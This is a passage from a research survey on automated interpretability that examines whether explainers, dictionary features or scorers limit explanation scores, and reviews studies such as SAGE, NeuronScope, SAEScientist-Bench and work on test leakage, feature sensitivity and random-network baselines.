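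Whether dictionary features belong to the network matters more when the aim is to rule something out. Paulo and Belrose point out that some researchers hoped to list all of a model's features in order to verify claims such as "a model will never lie". A single dictionary can't support such a claim, because the relevant feature may be missing from a dictionary of that size or appear only in one from another training run. Even a feature that is present may have exceptions that nobody has found.

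## Does a better explainer help when the units stay the same?

The feature for words starting with "S" had an exception for "short", which an explainer that only summarises passages could easily miss. An explainer that wrote its own test sentences might find it in a few tries. Some failures that look like faults in the units may therefore be faults in the explainer. Researchers can test this by changing only the explainer and keeping the units and the scorer the same. If scores rise, the original explainer was partly limiting them. If every explainer reaches about the same score, the limit may be the unit or the scorer.

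When better explainers stop raising the score, the limit may be the unit or the scorer, and the score alone doesn't show which. Suppose no explainer gets above 0.75 in detection on either of two features. The first responds to the phrase "so far" in half of the passages that activate it, and to nothing in particular in the rest. The best possible description covers only the first half, so its balanced accuracy is (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. The second feature follows a clear two-part rule. The explainer states both parts, but the scorer applies only the first and misses half of the activating passages, which also gives 0.75. Researchers would need a better unit in the first case and a better scorer in the second.

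Scores in Paulo and colleagues' pipeline seem to stall in this way. The 70b explainer did only slightly better than the 8b one, and Claude's explanations scored about the same as the 70b model's. However, the same explanations scored higher on average when a larger model scored them, so part of the apparent limit came from the scorer.

*FADE* (2025) reports a clearer benefit from improving the explainer. More capable models wrote better descriptions on almost every measure, and giving the explainer more example passages also helped. The paper suggests that a slightly inaccurate description may do more harm in a larger dictionary, because text that would still activate a broad feature may not activate a narrower one. If so, how much a better explainer helps depends on the unit.

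### Explaining in more than one attempt

The strongest argument that the explainer is at fault is that most studies give it only one attempt. It reads some passages and writes a description, but gets no feedback on whether the description is right. A person studying an unfamiliar feature would test it on a few sentences and revise the description if the results were surprising.

*Multi-shot AutoInterp* argues that many features seem uninterpretable for this reason. Its agents form a hypothesis about a feature, test it on new text and revise it based on the feature's activations. On features that are hard to interpret, their explanations predicted the features' behaviour with 7.7 percent greater accuracy than those from existing methods. From a baseline of 65 percent, that would be a rise to 70 percent if the gain is relative, or to about 73 percent if it is in percentage points. The agents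 also found that one feature that had puzzled the researchers responds to tokens expressing conceptual parallelism.

The gain is modest on either reading, and some of it could come from how the features were chosen. If researchers pick features because their first explanations scored badly, some of those scores will have been low by chance and would rise on any second attempt. The parallelism feature is better evidence for the argument, but one feature can't show how many others the same approach would work for.

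*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea by comparing its procedure with the one-shot method of Neuronpedia, a website that hosts dictionary features and their automated explanations. Both methods used GPT-5 and the same example passages, so only the procedure differed. In SAGE, GPT-5 first proposes four explanations of a feature from the ten passages that activate it most strongly. For each explanation, it writes a sentence that should activate the feature and runs it through the target model to see whether it does. It can then accept, reject or refine the explanation, or try another sentence to find out why the first one failed. If several different explanations survive, the final description includes them all.

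Han and colleagues studied ten features from each of four layers in three models. They used two scores. Generative accuracy is the share of new sentences, written from the explanation alone, that activate the feature to at least half of its highest recorded level. Predictive accuracy is the simulation score on passages that the explainer had not seen. Averaged over the layers, the results were:

| Model | Generative, one-shot | Generative, agent | Predictive, one-shot | Predictive, agent |
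|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4b | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The large gains are in generative accuracy, which is measured much like the agent's own checks. During its investigation, the agent repeatedly writes sentences from an explanation and checks whether they activate the feature, so it would tend to keep explanations that do well on this test. Predictive accuracy is less closely tied to this procedure, and for Qwen it barely improves. In a separate comparison, starting with 15 explanations instead of 5 raised predictive accuracy only from 0.648 to 0.667.

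One of the Qwen features shows how generative and predictive scores can differ. The one-shot explanation was "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", got no activation, and narrowed the description to "can't". Someone writing sentences from the first explanation would often choose the wrong contraction, so its generative accuracy would be low. But if the test passages contain few contractions other than "can't", the first explanation would predict activations almost as well as the agent's, so a predictive test could miss most of the improvement.

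### Five candidates and one winner

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system with two loops. One loop searches for features related to a topic, and the other explains them. To explain a feature, a language model writes a one-shot description and then revises it up to four times. At each step it writes prompts that should activate the feature and similar ones that shouldn't. The system ranks the descriptions on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and the difference in activation between the two sets of prompts, and picks the one with the best average rank.

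Marin-Llobet and Ferrando counted how often the winner was one of the revisions. The features came from sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 models.

| Language model | One-shot description won | A revision won | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.6% | 63.5% | 1,600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8% | 79.2% | 300 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.7% | 83.3% | 60 |

They conclude that revision consistently beats the one-shot baseline, but the baseline competes alone against four revisions. If all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would win 80 percent of the time. Gemini's revisions won at almost exactly that rate. Claude's won for 50 of 60 features, compared with 48 expected by chance. GPT-4o mini's first attempt won far more often than the 20 percent expected by chance, which suggests that its revisions usually made the description worse. The win rates therefore don't show that revising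 helps, although the trend across the three models fits the view that stronger explainers revise better.

Individual cases are more persuasive. For example, the one-shot description of one feature was about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting. The feature responds to informal French, which only the revised descriptions mentioned.

The same case shows how unstable the measures are. The second and third revisions both describe informal French in discussions of technology, in nearly the same words. Prompts meant to activate the feature did so 2.53 standard deviations more strongly than the controls for the second revision, but 0.72 less strongly for the third. Since the descriptions are so similar, most of this gap must come from the specific prompts the language model wrote. A system that compares five descriptions on a couple of dozen prompts each will often choose one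 by luck.

Revision with GPT-4o mini took 13 calls to the language model and cost about $0.006 per feature, which is cheap but roughly 34 times the cost of one attempt. A fair comparison would be with the best of about 34 separate one-shot descriptions, which would cost the same in total.

### Nineteen failures in fifty explanations

In a project from autumn 2025, Parkhamchuk and Payne started from the failures. They took the first 50 features of a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B and checked the explanations that Delphi, the pipeline from Paulo and colleagues, had written. A good explanation had to cover most of the feature's activations, be brief, survive attempts to break it, have clear boundaries, and mention the feature's effect on the output where there was one. Nineteen of the 50 failed on at least one count:

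- Seven were too broad or too narrow, because the pipeline had not explored weaker activations or near misses.
- Seven described inputs when the feature is better understood by its effect on the next token.
- Two were wrong. One described "short substrings", but the feature responds to tokens ending in "u".
- Three were unclear or too long. One spent 89 words listing days and times for a feature about dates in formal event announcements.

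Most of these failures look like faults of the explainer, because in each case a person found a better description of the same feature. Parkhamchuk and Payne therefore built an agent with a tool for each kind of failure. It could sample passages from the whole range of activations, write sentences meant to disprove its own hypothesis, steer the model, score its drafts, and save notes to consult before writing its final answer. The agent and the scorer both ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and each explanation cost between $0.39 and $1.70.

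They then compared the agent with Delphi and with human interpretability experts, who could use prompt tests and steering on Neuronpedia. Twenty-seven features had scores for all three. The embedding score in the table compares explanations with passages using numerical representations of the texts.

| Explainer | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
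| Delphi, one attempt | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The post's opening summary compares 58 percent for the experts with 82 and 84 percent for the other two. But 58 percent is the experts' detection score and the other figures are averages, so the real gap is about 14 to 16 points.

The agent did no better than a single attempt, much as Haklay and colleagues found with their agent for circuits. It forgot early findings during long runs and sometimes made a correct explanation worse by refining it. On one feature it tested four theories, then used 45 attempts to reword its answer for a 2 percent gain. As Parkhamchuk and Payne adjusted its instructions, its explanations came to resemble Delphi's because explanations in that style scored well.

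They also sorted the features by concentration, the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its most common token. The best score among the three explainers fell as features became less concentrated.

| Share on the most common token | Features | Best score | Delphi | Agent | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 91.6% | 89.5% | 91.6% | 70.0% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 89.3% | 87.2% | 83.1% | 70.2% |
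| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 79.0% | 77.6% | 75.6% | 67.0% |
| Below 0.1 | 5 | 76.7% | 76.2% | 74.2% | 59.5% |

### Whether the features or the scorer set the ceiling

Parkhamchuk and Payne infer that the quality of the features may limit how good the explanations can be. If a feature has been split, has absorbed exceptions or mixes several meanings, no single sentence will cover all its activations, and every explainer will reach about the same limit. They call the evidence for this weak. The pattern in the last table is consistent with their inference, since a feature that responds mostly to one token is easy to describe and a diffuse one may have no short description.

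The experts' results suggest that something besides the features limited the scores. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the human explanations the best of the three by their own criteria, yet these scored worst by a wide margin and fell 27 points behind Delphi in detection. If the features were the only limit, careful explanations should have scored about as well as the others.

Some individual scores are hard to attribute to the features. For one feature, Delphi wrote "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5 percent in detection. The human explanation, which also covered "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase activates the feature, scored 59 percent. The scorer could clearly recognise a pattern in the passages from Delphi's short explanation, and it would have accepted the same passages if it had understood the longer one. For another feature, the expert described grammatical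 words used in nonstandard ways. This explanation held up in manual testing but scored 30.5 percent, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Reversing every answer would have given 69.5 percent, so the scorer seems to have applied the explanation backwards.

The embedding scores support the same conclusion. They don't require a language model to apply the explanation as a rule, and the experts trailed by only 1.6 points on them. This support is limited because an embedding may reflect little more than a shared topic.

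Parkhamchuk and Payne offer a reason why careful explanations score worse. A feature's strongest activations often look clean, but weaker ones make up more than 98 percent of the total and are much noisier. An explanation that covers them needs qualifications, which make the scorer less accurate. Their scorer was a small model, and Paulo and colleagues had already found that larger scorers do better with the same explanations. In that earlier study, human explanations scored as well as those of the best model, so human explanations don't always score badly. The experts in Parkhamchuk and Payne's project may have done worse because they wrote to satisfy five criteria that the scorer didn't use.

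The scorer tests whether an explanation predicts which inputs activate a feature, which is the wrong test for features that mainly affect the output. An expert's explanation that one feature anticipates a next token related to applications scored 55 percent, while Delphi's description of the feature's inputs scored 85.5 percent. About 15 percent of the features that Parkhamchuk and Payne examined mainly affect the output. The agent could steer the model to discover such effects, but rarely did, because steering didn't improve its detection or fuzzing scores. The intervention scoring that Paulo and colleagues proposed would have rewarded the agent for steering.

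It is also unclear whether the scores had reached a ceiling. A simple script that tried several explanation strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both Delphi and the agent, so the scores could still rise, though Parkhamchuk and Payne regard this as gaming the scorer rather than better explanation. The sample was also very small, with five features in each of three groups. The decline from 91.6 to 76.7 percent is consistent with poor features, but diffuse features would also need longer, more qualified explanations, which this scorer handled badly.

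### Splitting a neuron before explaining it

An agent can also raise its scores by changing what it explains. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) object that most methods force a single description on neurons with several meanings. In their method, GPT-4o first writes long explanations of a neuron from the passages that activate it most strongly, keeping every plausible cue. It then splits these into single conditions, such as "activates at the start of a comment in code". A clustering algorithm groups similar conditions by their embeddings, and the condition nearest the centre of each group becomes that group's explanation. GPT-4o then revises each explanation up to five times, each time proposing eight candidates and keeping the one that best predicts the neuron's activations.

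Liu and colleagues applied this to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. Neurons had about five clusters on average in Llama 3.1 8B, and between two and three in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Revision raised the correlation with real activations by about 0.05 for Llama, 0.06 to 0.10 for Gemma and 0.10 for Qwen.

Both versions in that comparison use the same clusters, so the gains are evidence that a better explainer helps, but they don't show what the splitting contributes. Liu and colleagues define the best explanation of a cluster as the one that best predicts the neuron's activations on that cluster's passages. By this definition, "violins" could perfectly explain one cluster for a neuron that also responds to taxes. The unit is now a subset of the neuron's activations, so a high score on it can't be compared with a score for the whole neuron.

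It's also unclear whether the network has such units. The clusters come from what GPT-4o happened to write, whereas the arithmetic of a gated neuron keeps its poles separate. One Llama neuron responds to Corvallis, Fort Collins, Auburn, Rolla, Pullman, Stillwater and a few similar towns. NeuronScope gave it three explanations: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. Each explanation is a special case of the next. The listed towns are all American university towns, so that phrase alone might have covered the neuron. Here the splitting seems to have made a neuron with one meaning look polysemantic.

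### Finding the right feature among 131,072

Most of these experiments give the explainer a unit and ask for a description. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) reverses the task. An agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese text or clinical symptoms, and must find the feature that best represents it in a dictionary of 131,072 features for Gemma 2 9B. Experts chose a reference feature for each of 20 concepts, which makes the cause of a failure easier to identify. If the agent submits a feature worse than the reference, the dictionary contained a better one that the agent didn't find.

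The agent writes its own test passages, up to 64 at a time. A tool shows which features are most active on them, or how active particular candidates are. When the agent has submitted one feature, Tan and colleagues evaluate it in three ways:

- Rank compares how prominent the feature is on new passages about the concept with how prominent the reference is. The score is 100 × 2r_e / (r + r_e), where r is the submitted feature's average position in the dictionary and r_e is the reference's. If the reference is 10th on average and the submitted feature is 30th, the score is 50.
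- Activation is 100 × (2 × AUC − 1), or zero if that is negative. It measures how well the feature separates passages about the concept from unrelated or easily confused ones, such as English text about Portugal. An AUC of 0.96 gives 92.
- Steering measures how much the concept appears in the model's output when researchers add the feature's direction to its activations. A judge model, GPT-4o, rates the output from 0 to 4. The score is the gain over the ordinary output or over steering in a random direction, whichever is rated higher, as a percentage of 4.

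Ten agents each tried every task three times. The table gives the reference features' scores and those of six of the agents.

| | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 | 65.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
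| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The top three agents are too close to rank because their overall scores varied by up to 2 points between runs. Among the models that could be matched to a general index of AI capability, the ranking correlated strongly with that index (0.80). So with the dictionary held fixed, more capable models tended to find better features, as we would expect if the agent limits the results.

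Some errors would have happened with any dictionary, because the agents misread their own results. When Claude Opus 5 looked for a Portuguese feature, it wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then submitted a feature whose activation was 4.50 on the English sentence and only 3.81 on the Portuguese one. Kimi K3 found the reference feature, which activated at 26.33 on Kimi's Portuguese sentence and 0 on its English one. In the clinical task, GLM-5.2 chose a feature that reached 70.25 on a medical history containing no symptoms, and dismissed this activation as negligible in its report.

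The same agents could also be careful. When Claude Opus 5 looked for a feature about cats, it found a candidate that had an activation of 32.92 on sentences about real cats. It then tested "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", which gave activations of 44.00 and 24.54, and correctly concluded that the feature detects the letters "cat". An explainer that read only the animal passages with the highest activations would have had no reason to try either phrase.

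Running more experiments did not reliably help. Kimi K3 called the tool about five times per task, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which came sixth, called it about 21 times. Tan and colleagues attribute success to choosing counterexamples well and reading the results accurately.

The gap is largest for steering, and Tan and colleagues take this as the agents' main weakness, but part of the gap may come from the set-up rather than the agents' judgement. The agents' tool only measured activations, so the agents couldn't test steering before submitting a feature. Some of the reference features came from Neuronpedia's public steering presets, which people presumably chose because they steer well. The reference features also kept a fixed steering strength, while Tan and colleagues tuned the strength for other features to avoid garbled output.

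The overall score can also understate how good a feature is. GPT-5.6 Sol's Portuguese feature separated the test passages perfectly and steered slightly better than the reference feature (88.8 compared with 85.0). But its activations were weak, so it received a rank score of 4.0, which lowered its overall score to 64.2. An agent that finds a different but useful feature looks as if it has failed when it is measured against only one reference feature.

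Even the reference features, which experts chose, scored only 57.8 for steering, a little over halfway up the scale. A better agent might not remove the remaining shortfall, which could come from limits of the dictionary, of steering with a single feature, or of the judge.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

Paulo and colleagues varied the unit, the explainer and the scorer, but in separate comparisons. To tell the effects of the three factors apart, researchers would have to vary them together, with every explainer describing every unit and every scorer grading every description. A careful explanation may score higher than a short one only when the scorer is capable, and changing one factor at a time would miss that.

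Some of the units should have known functions, such as those in the small transformers that Khan and colleagues used for circuits or in dictionaries trained on artificial data. Researchers can write the correct description of such a unit themselves and give it to the scorer. If the correct description scores 0.90 and the explainer's description scores 0.80, the explainer accounts for the 0.10 difference between them. The scorer or the test passages account for the remaining 0.10 below a perfect score of 1.

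Real neurons and features have no such answer key, but researchers can estimate how predictable each one is by training an ordinary classifier on many passages to predict when the unit is active. If the classifier reaches only 0.77, an explanation that scores 0.76 is about as good as researchers can expect from such passages. If the classifier reaches 0.95, the explanation is missing a pattern. A stronger explainer might find that pattern, or nobody might be able to put it into a few words.

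The experiment would also need two safeguards that most of the agent studies lack. The final test should use passages and a scorer that the agent could not access while revising, so that it can't fit its wording to them. A one-shot explainer should also get the same budget as the agent, with its best attempt chosen in the same way. Otherwise, the experiment couldn't distinguish a gain from repeated testing from a gain from having more attempts.

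A much smaller study could already test the two readings of Parkhamchuk and Payne's result by having people, instead of Claude Haiku 4.5, use each explanation of the 27 features to pick out the activating passages. If people did better with the experts' explanations than with Delphi's, the problem was the scorer. If they did no better, and still did poorly on the diffuse features, the case against the features would be much stronger.

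## What explanation scores measure

A faulty scorer can give a good explanation a low score, as may have happened with the human experts' explanations, or a poor explanation a high one. The score also depends heavily on which passages the test includes.

### Strong and weak activations

A unit's strongest activations usually look easier to interpret than its weak ones. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) measures this difference with an intruder test. A judge sees five passages with some tokens highlighted. Four of them activate a dictionary feature at about the same strength, and the fifth, the intruder, activates only other features. The judge tries to pick the intruder, and would be right 20 percent of the time by guessing. The test doesn't require a written explanation, so a feature can score well even if its meaning is hard to put into words.

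Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They found the intruder 65 percent of the time on average, and 78 percent when the passages came from the strongest activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was somewhat less accurate, but its results for individual features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs. Llama 3.1 8b was right only 27 percent of the time, so the same features would have looked almost uninterpretable if it had been the judge.

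Language models, too, were less accurate on weak activations, though still well above chance. In a variant of the test, all five passages activated the feature, and the intruder differed only in how strongly it did so. Llama 3.1 70b found a weak intruder among four strong passages up to 51 percent of the time, which suggests that some features respond to different things at different activation strengths.

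The choice of test passages can change an explanation's score a great deal. Suppose a scorer using an explanation accepts 95 percent of passages from the strongest tenth of a feature's activations, 60 percent of the other activating passages and 5 percent of non-activating ones. The balanced accuracy is 0.95 if the activating passages in the test come only from the strongest tenth, and 0.79 if they are drawn from the whole range.

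*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports that the text corpus, the sampling, the explainer and the phrasing together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of dictionary did. Changing the corpus or the sample of passages also changed the list of top-scoring features, and agreement between the lists was close to chance.

### Tests that give away the answer

The way a pipeline builds its test can also reveal the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia stores for GPT-2 small. Each activating passage is a window of 17 tokens cut around the feature's strongest activation, so the peak is on the middle token in 91.3 percent of them. The middle token is almost always highlighted in these passages and almost never in the non-activating ones. A rule that accepts a passage whenever its middle token is highlighted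 therefore does very well without using the explanation or the text.

| Test | Rule | Rule's score | Language models' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, GPT-2 small (500 features) | Is the middle token highlighted? | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, Gemma 2 2B (12 features) | How many tokens are highlighted? | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Simulation, GPT-2 XL (400 neurons) | Is the passage among the first five listed? | 0.227 | 0.160 |

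The fuzzing scores are balanced accuracies and the simulation scores are correlations. Neuronpedia did not store which tokens it had highlighted, so Chen rebuilt the highlighting from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version of the code Neuronpedia had used. If the highlights in the non-activating passages were placed randomly, the first rule's score would fall to 0.880 and would no longer be significantly better than the language models' scores. But a rule that only counts the highlighted tokens does not depend on their positions, and it scored 0.969 on the same GPT-2 tests.

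The simulation result uses data from OpenAI's 2023 study, where each neuron's five most strongly activating passages come first. GPT-4 did not see this order when it made its predictions, but the result still shows how much credit a scorer can get for identifying active passages without identifying the active tokens. Suppose a neuron's activations are 0, 0, 8 and 0 on one passage and all zero on another of the same length. A scorer that predicts 1 for every token of the first passage and 0 for every token of the second gets a correlation of 0.38 with the actual activations.

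Language models don't necessarily follow a cue that the test contains. In Chen's data, the middle-token cue pointed to the wrong answer for only 16 items per scorer, but each of the three language models answered 14 or 15 of them correctly. When Paulo and colleagues assigned explanations at random, the scores fell to 0.51, which would be unlikely if the scorer had relied on such cues. Chen also compared Neuronpedia's windows with windows cut at random positions, using Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Jev's average simulation score was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's windows and 0.331 on the randomly cut ones, but the features ranked in a similar order (correlation 0.73). On the randomly cut windows, shuffled explanations scored only 0.013, so Jev was using the explanations.

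Scores from different pipelines are therefore hard to compare, although the evidence doesn't show that rankings within a pipeline are wrong. Chen recommends that researchers accompany every score with the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation. A simpler leak also needs fixing, because in the version of Delphi that Chen examined, the explainer had already seen 10 of each feature's 50 activating test passages.

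### Features that miss most matching text

Most tests check whether the passages that activate a feature fit its explanation. They seldom check whether passages that fit the explanation activate the feature. The share of fitting passages that activate it is the feature's sensitivity.

Suppose that 1,000 passages in a corpus of a million mention chess, and that a feature is active on 300 of them and on nothing else. The explanation "mentions of chess" fits every activation, but the feature's sensitivity is only 30 percent, so someone who used it to find discussions of chess would miss 70 percent of them. A detection test with 100 activating and 100 random non-activating passages would almost certainly not reveal this. Only 0.07 percent of the non-activating passages (700 of 999,700) mention chess, so the test would probably include none of them and the explanation would score 1. If half of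 the non-activating passages in the test were about chess, the scorer would wrongly accept those 50 and the score would be (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collect 15 short passages that activate a feature, ask GPT-4.1-mini to write ten more of the same kind, and measure the feature's sensitivity by counting how many of the new passages activate it. They do not give GPT-4.1-mini an explanation of the feature. In early trials, adding an automated explanation made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some explanations were too general.

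The team tested 2,061 features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, only 82, or about 6 percent, had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of these had 0.2 or less. Their interpretability scores do not reveal this low sensitivity. Across all the tested features, the correlation between score and sensitivity was 0.24.

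Low sensitivity could mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor passages. To check this, human raters compared passages with a feature's real examples without knowing where each one came from. They rated 79 percent of the generated passages that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 percent of passages that did activate it. This makes poor writing an unlikely explanation for most failures. The raters could still have missed a real distinction, as the one-shot explainer did with the feature that responds to "can't" but not to "won't" or "don't". Such a feature has a narrower meaning than people assume, and a better explanation would raise its measured sensitivity. Tian and colleagues also found eight features with high scores and a sensitivity of zero, but three of these may have failed only because the new passages began with the target word, with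 no context before it.

Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of a million. The decline remained after the team adjusted for how often features are active, and it appeared in all seven types of dictionary they tested, including Matryoshka dictionaries. These averages leave out features that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. That filter removed 51 percent of the features sampled from the smaller dictionaries and 79 percent from the largest, so the averages describe only the simpler features that remained.

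Detection scores can move in the opposite direction. In Paulo and colleagues' comparison, the larger of the two Gemma 2 9b dictionaries scored higher. A researcher who chose a dictionary by detection score could therefore pick one whose features miss more of the text their explanations describe.

### Dictionaries trained on random networks

An explanation can also score well when the network has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues saw signs of this when they shuffled the weights of a one-layer model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of each model:

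- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with random weights in place of the learned ones, either throughout or everywhere except the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers
- a control in which every occurrence of a token received new random numbers, so that "dog" looked different each time

Llama 3.1 70b generated explanations for 100 features from each dictionary and scored them by fuzzing. For the largest model, results for the trained and random versions overlapped, and the control was near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider for the smallest models.

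A random network can produce features that are easy to explain because it still treats each token consistently. Suppose the activations entering a layer are x = Dz, where z is a long list, mostly zeros, that records what is present in the text, and the columns of D are the matching directions. A random weight matrix W turns x into Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so a sparse autoencoder can still find the few active entries. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may also make activations sparser than their inputs, and they leave open which effect matters more.

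Many of the resulting features respond to a single word. In a Pythia model that had not started training, one feature was active on "trainers" and another on "papers". To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens:

H = −Σ p_t ln p_t

Here p_t is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. The entropy is 0 if all the activation falls on one token and ln 8, or about 2.08, if it is spread evenly over eight tokens. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as we would expect if features there were more abstract, but stayed low in the random models. The control had high entropy but its explanations scored badly, so high entropy alone is not a sign of learning. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and were still explained accurately.

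Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score does not show that a dictionary has found anything the network learned to compute. They do not claim that dictionaries for trained models fail to find such things, but they recommend routinely including a random network for comparison. Paulo and colleagues' control, a dictionary with random weights applied to a trained model, scored only about 0.55. Together, these results suggest that a high score requires a trained dictionary but not always a trained network.

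### Explaining what a feature does to the output

Some features need an output-centred explanation, which describes what they make the model write. To get one, researchers steer the model with the feature and show the explainer how the model's output changes. Paulo and Belrose cite two examples of this approach, one by Paulo and colleagues and the other a 2025 study by Gur-Arieh and others. In both, the score measures how well the explanation predicts the effects of steering.

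The intervention scoring described earlier works this way. Suppose the scorer assigns the explanation "words about reputation" a probability of 0.0005 given the model's ordinary text and 0.002 given the steered text. The explanation is four times as probable with steering, so it fits the feature's effect. An explanation of the feature's inputs, such as "the end of a clause about a company", might not become any more probable, even if it predicted the feature's activations perfectly.

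Tigges and colleagues had some success when they replaced strong neuron activations with ones simulated from descriptions. Paulo and Belrose cite an earlier attempt to do this for dictionary features, with mostly negative results. A prediction can be accurate enough to separate active from inactive passages but not accurate enough for the network to use.

### Finding the stage that failed

Using several scores may not reveal why an explanation did badly, because the scores can disagree. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that standard measures of a dictionary's interpretability do not correlate with one another for vision models.

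Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a system that guides experts through three stages of looking for the fault. The expert first compares pairs of similar features to see whether they divide one concept arbitrarily. Next, the expert sees the passages that activate a feature, alongside explanations by three language models, and decides whether the explanations fit. If they don't, the expert decides in the last stage whether the explainers missed a pattern or the feature has none. The experts label only a small number of features, and a classifier learns from these labels to sort the rest.

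One pair of features shows why the first stage is useful. A feature in a Gemma 2 9b dictionary was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each explanation was accurate by itself, so scoring either feature alone would not have revealed the problem.

Three experts each spent about two hours diagnosing this dictionary of 16,384 features. The table shows the totals after the classifier sorted the rest.

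| | Well explained | No coherent pattern | Explainers missed a pattern | Arbitrary split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 8,403 | 7,123 | 801 | 57 |
| Expert 2 | 7,567 | 7,369 | 1,430 | 18 |
| Expert 3 | 7,319 | 7,613 | 1,410 | 42 |

Most of the failures therefore seem to come from the dictionary. Parkhamchuk and Payne nearly reached the opposite conclusion about their 19 failed explanations, because a person had found a better description in each case. The difference may be partly due to the time and tools available. The experts using DECODE spent about a minute on each feature they labelled in the later stages and couldn't test their own sentences, so they may have missed a pattern in some of the features with "no coherent pattern". One expert rejected the explanation "missing" for a feature, then accepted it after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". Kim and colleagues also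 acknowledge that features defined by their effect on the output may need their own category.

The totals are also less certain than they look. One of the researchers, assisted by Claude Opus 4.8, spent about eight hours relabelling 233 of the features as a reference. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the reference across all five of DECODE's categories, the experts' labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65, but the classifier's scored between 0.23 and 0.29.

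DECODE has no category for a faulty scorer, but the study provides evidence of one. When Kim and colleagues replaced the experts with a rule that used only automated measures, the rule classified 58 percent of the features without a coherent pattern as well explained. It recognised only 10 percent of them as lacking a coherent pattern, while the experts' sessions recognised between 67 and 87 percent. The rule's cut-off was an average score of 0.35, below the 0.5 that random guessing would give, so a stricter cut-off might have classified fewer of these features as well explained.

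### From predicting a unit to showing that the model uses it

Even a perfect activation score would not show whether the network uses the unit. Suppose that a feature is active on 90 of 100 prompts that a model refuses to answer and on 5 of 100 that it answers. The explanation "requests the model refuses" predicts when the feature is active with a balanced accuracy of about 0.93. But if the model refuses exactly the same prompts when researchers set the feature to zero, the feature may only reflect something that an earlier layer detected and passed on by another route.

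Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate three kinds of claim, which they take from Judea Pearl's work on causation. An association means that the activations h help to predict refusal y, or P(y | h) ≠ P(y). An intervention tests whether replacing the activations with chosen values, h̃, changes how often the model refuses:

P(y | do(h := h̃)) ≠ P(y)

A counterfactual claim concerns one case, such as whether a different activation would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that got past its safeguards. Each kind of claim needs stronger evidence than the one before. Detection, fuzzing and simulation provide only evidence of association, so they can't support the claim that a feature controls refusal.

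Intervening is not always enough either. Hu and colleagues distinguish between showing that a component matters and showing what it does, using an example from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing immediately, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The sudden change had also disturbed other circuits. Removing an attention head can instead understate its importance, since other components may compensate.

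Several explanations can also fit the same evidence equally well. Joshi and colleagues call such a set of explanations an equivalence class. If every angry passage in a test is about politics and every calm one is about something else, "anger" and "politics" will get the same score. Adding calm passages about politics and angry ones about football would separate the two, but researchers can only rule out alternatives they have thought to test.

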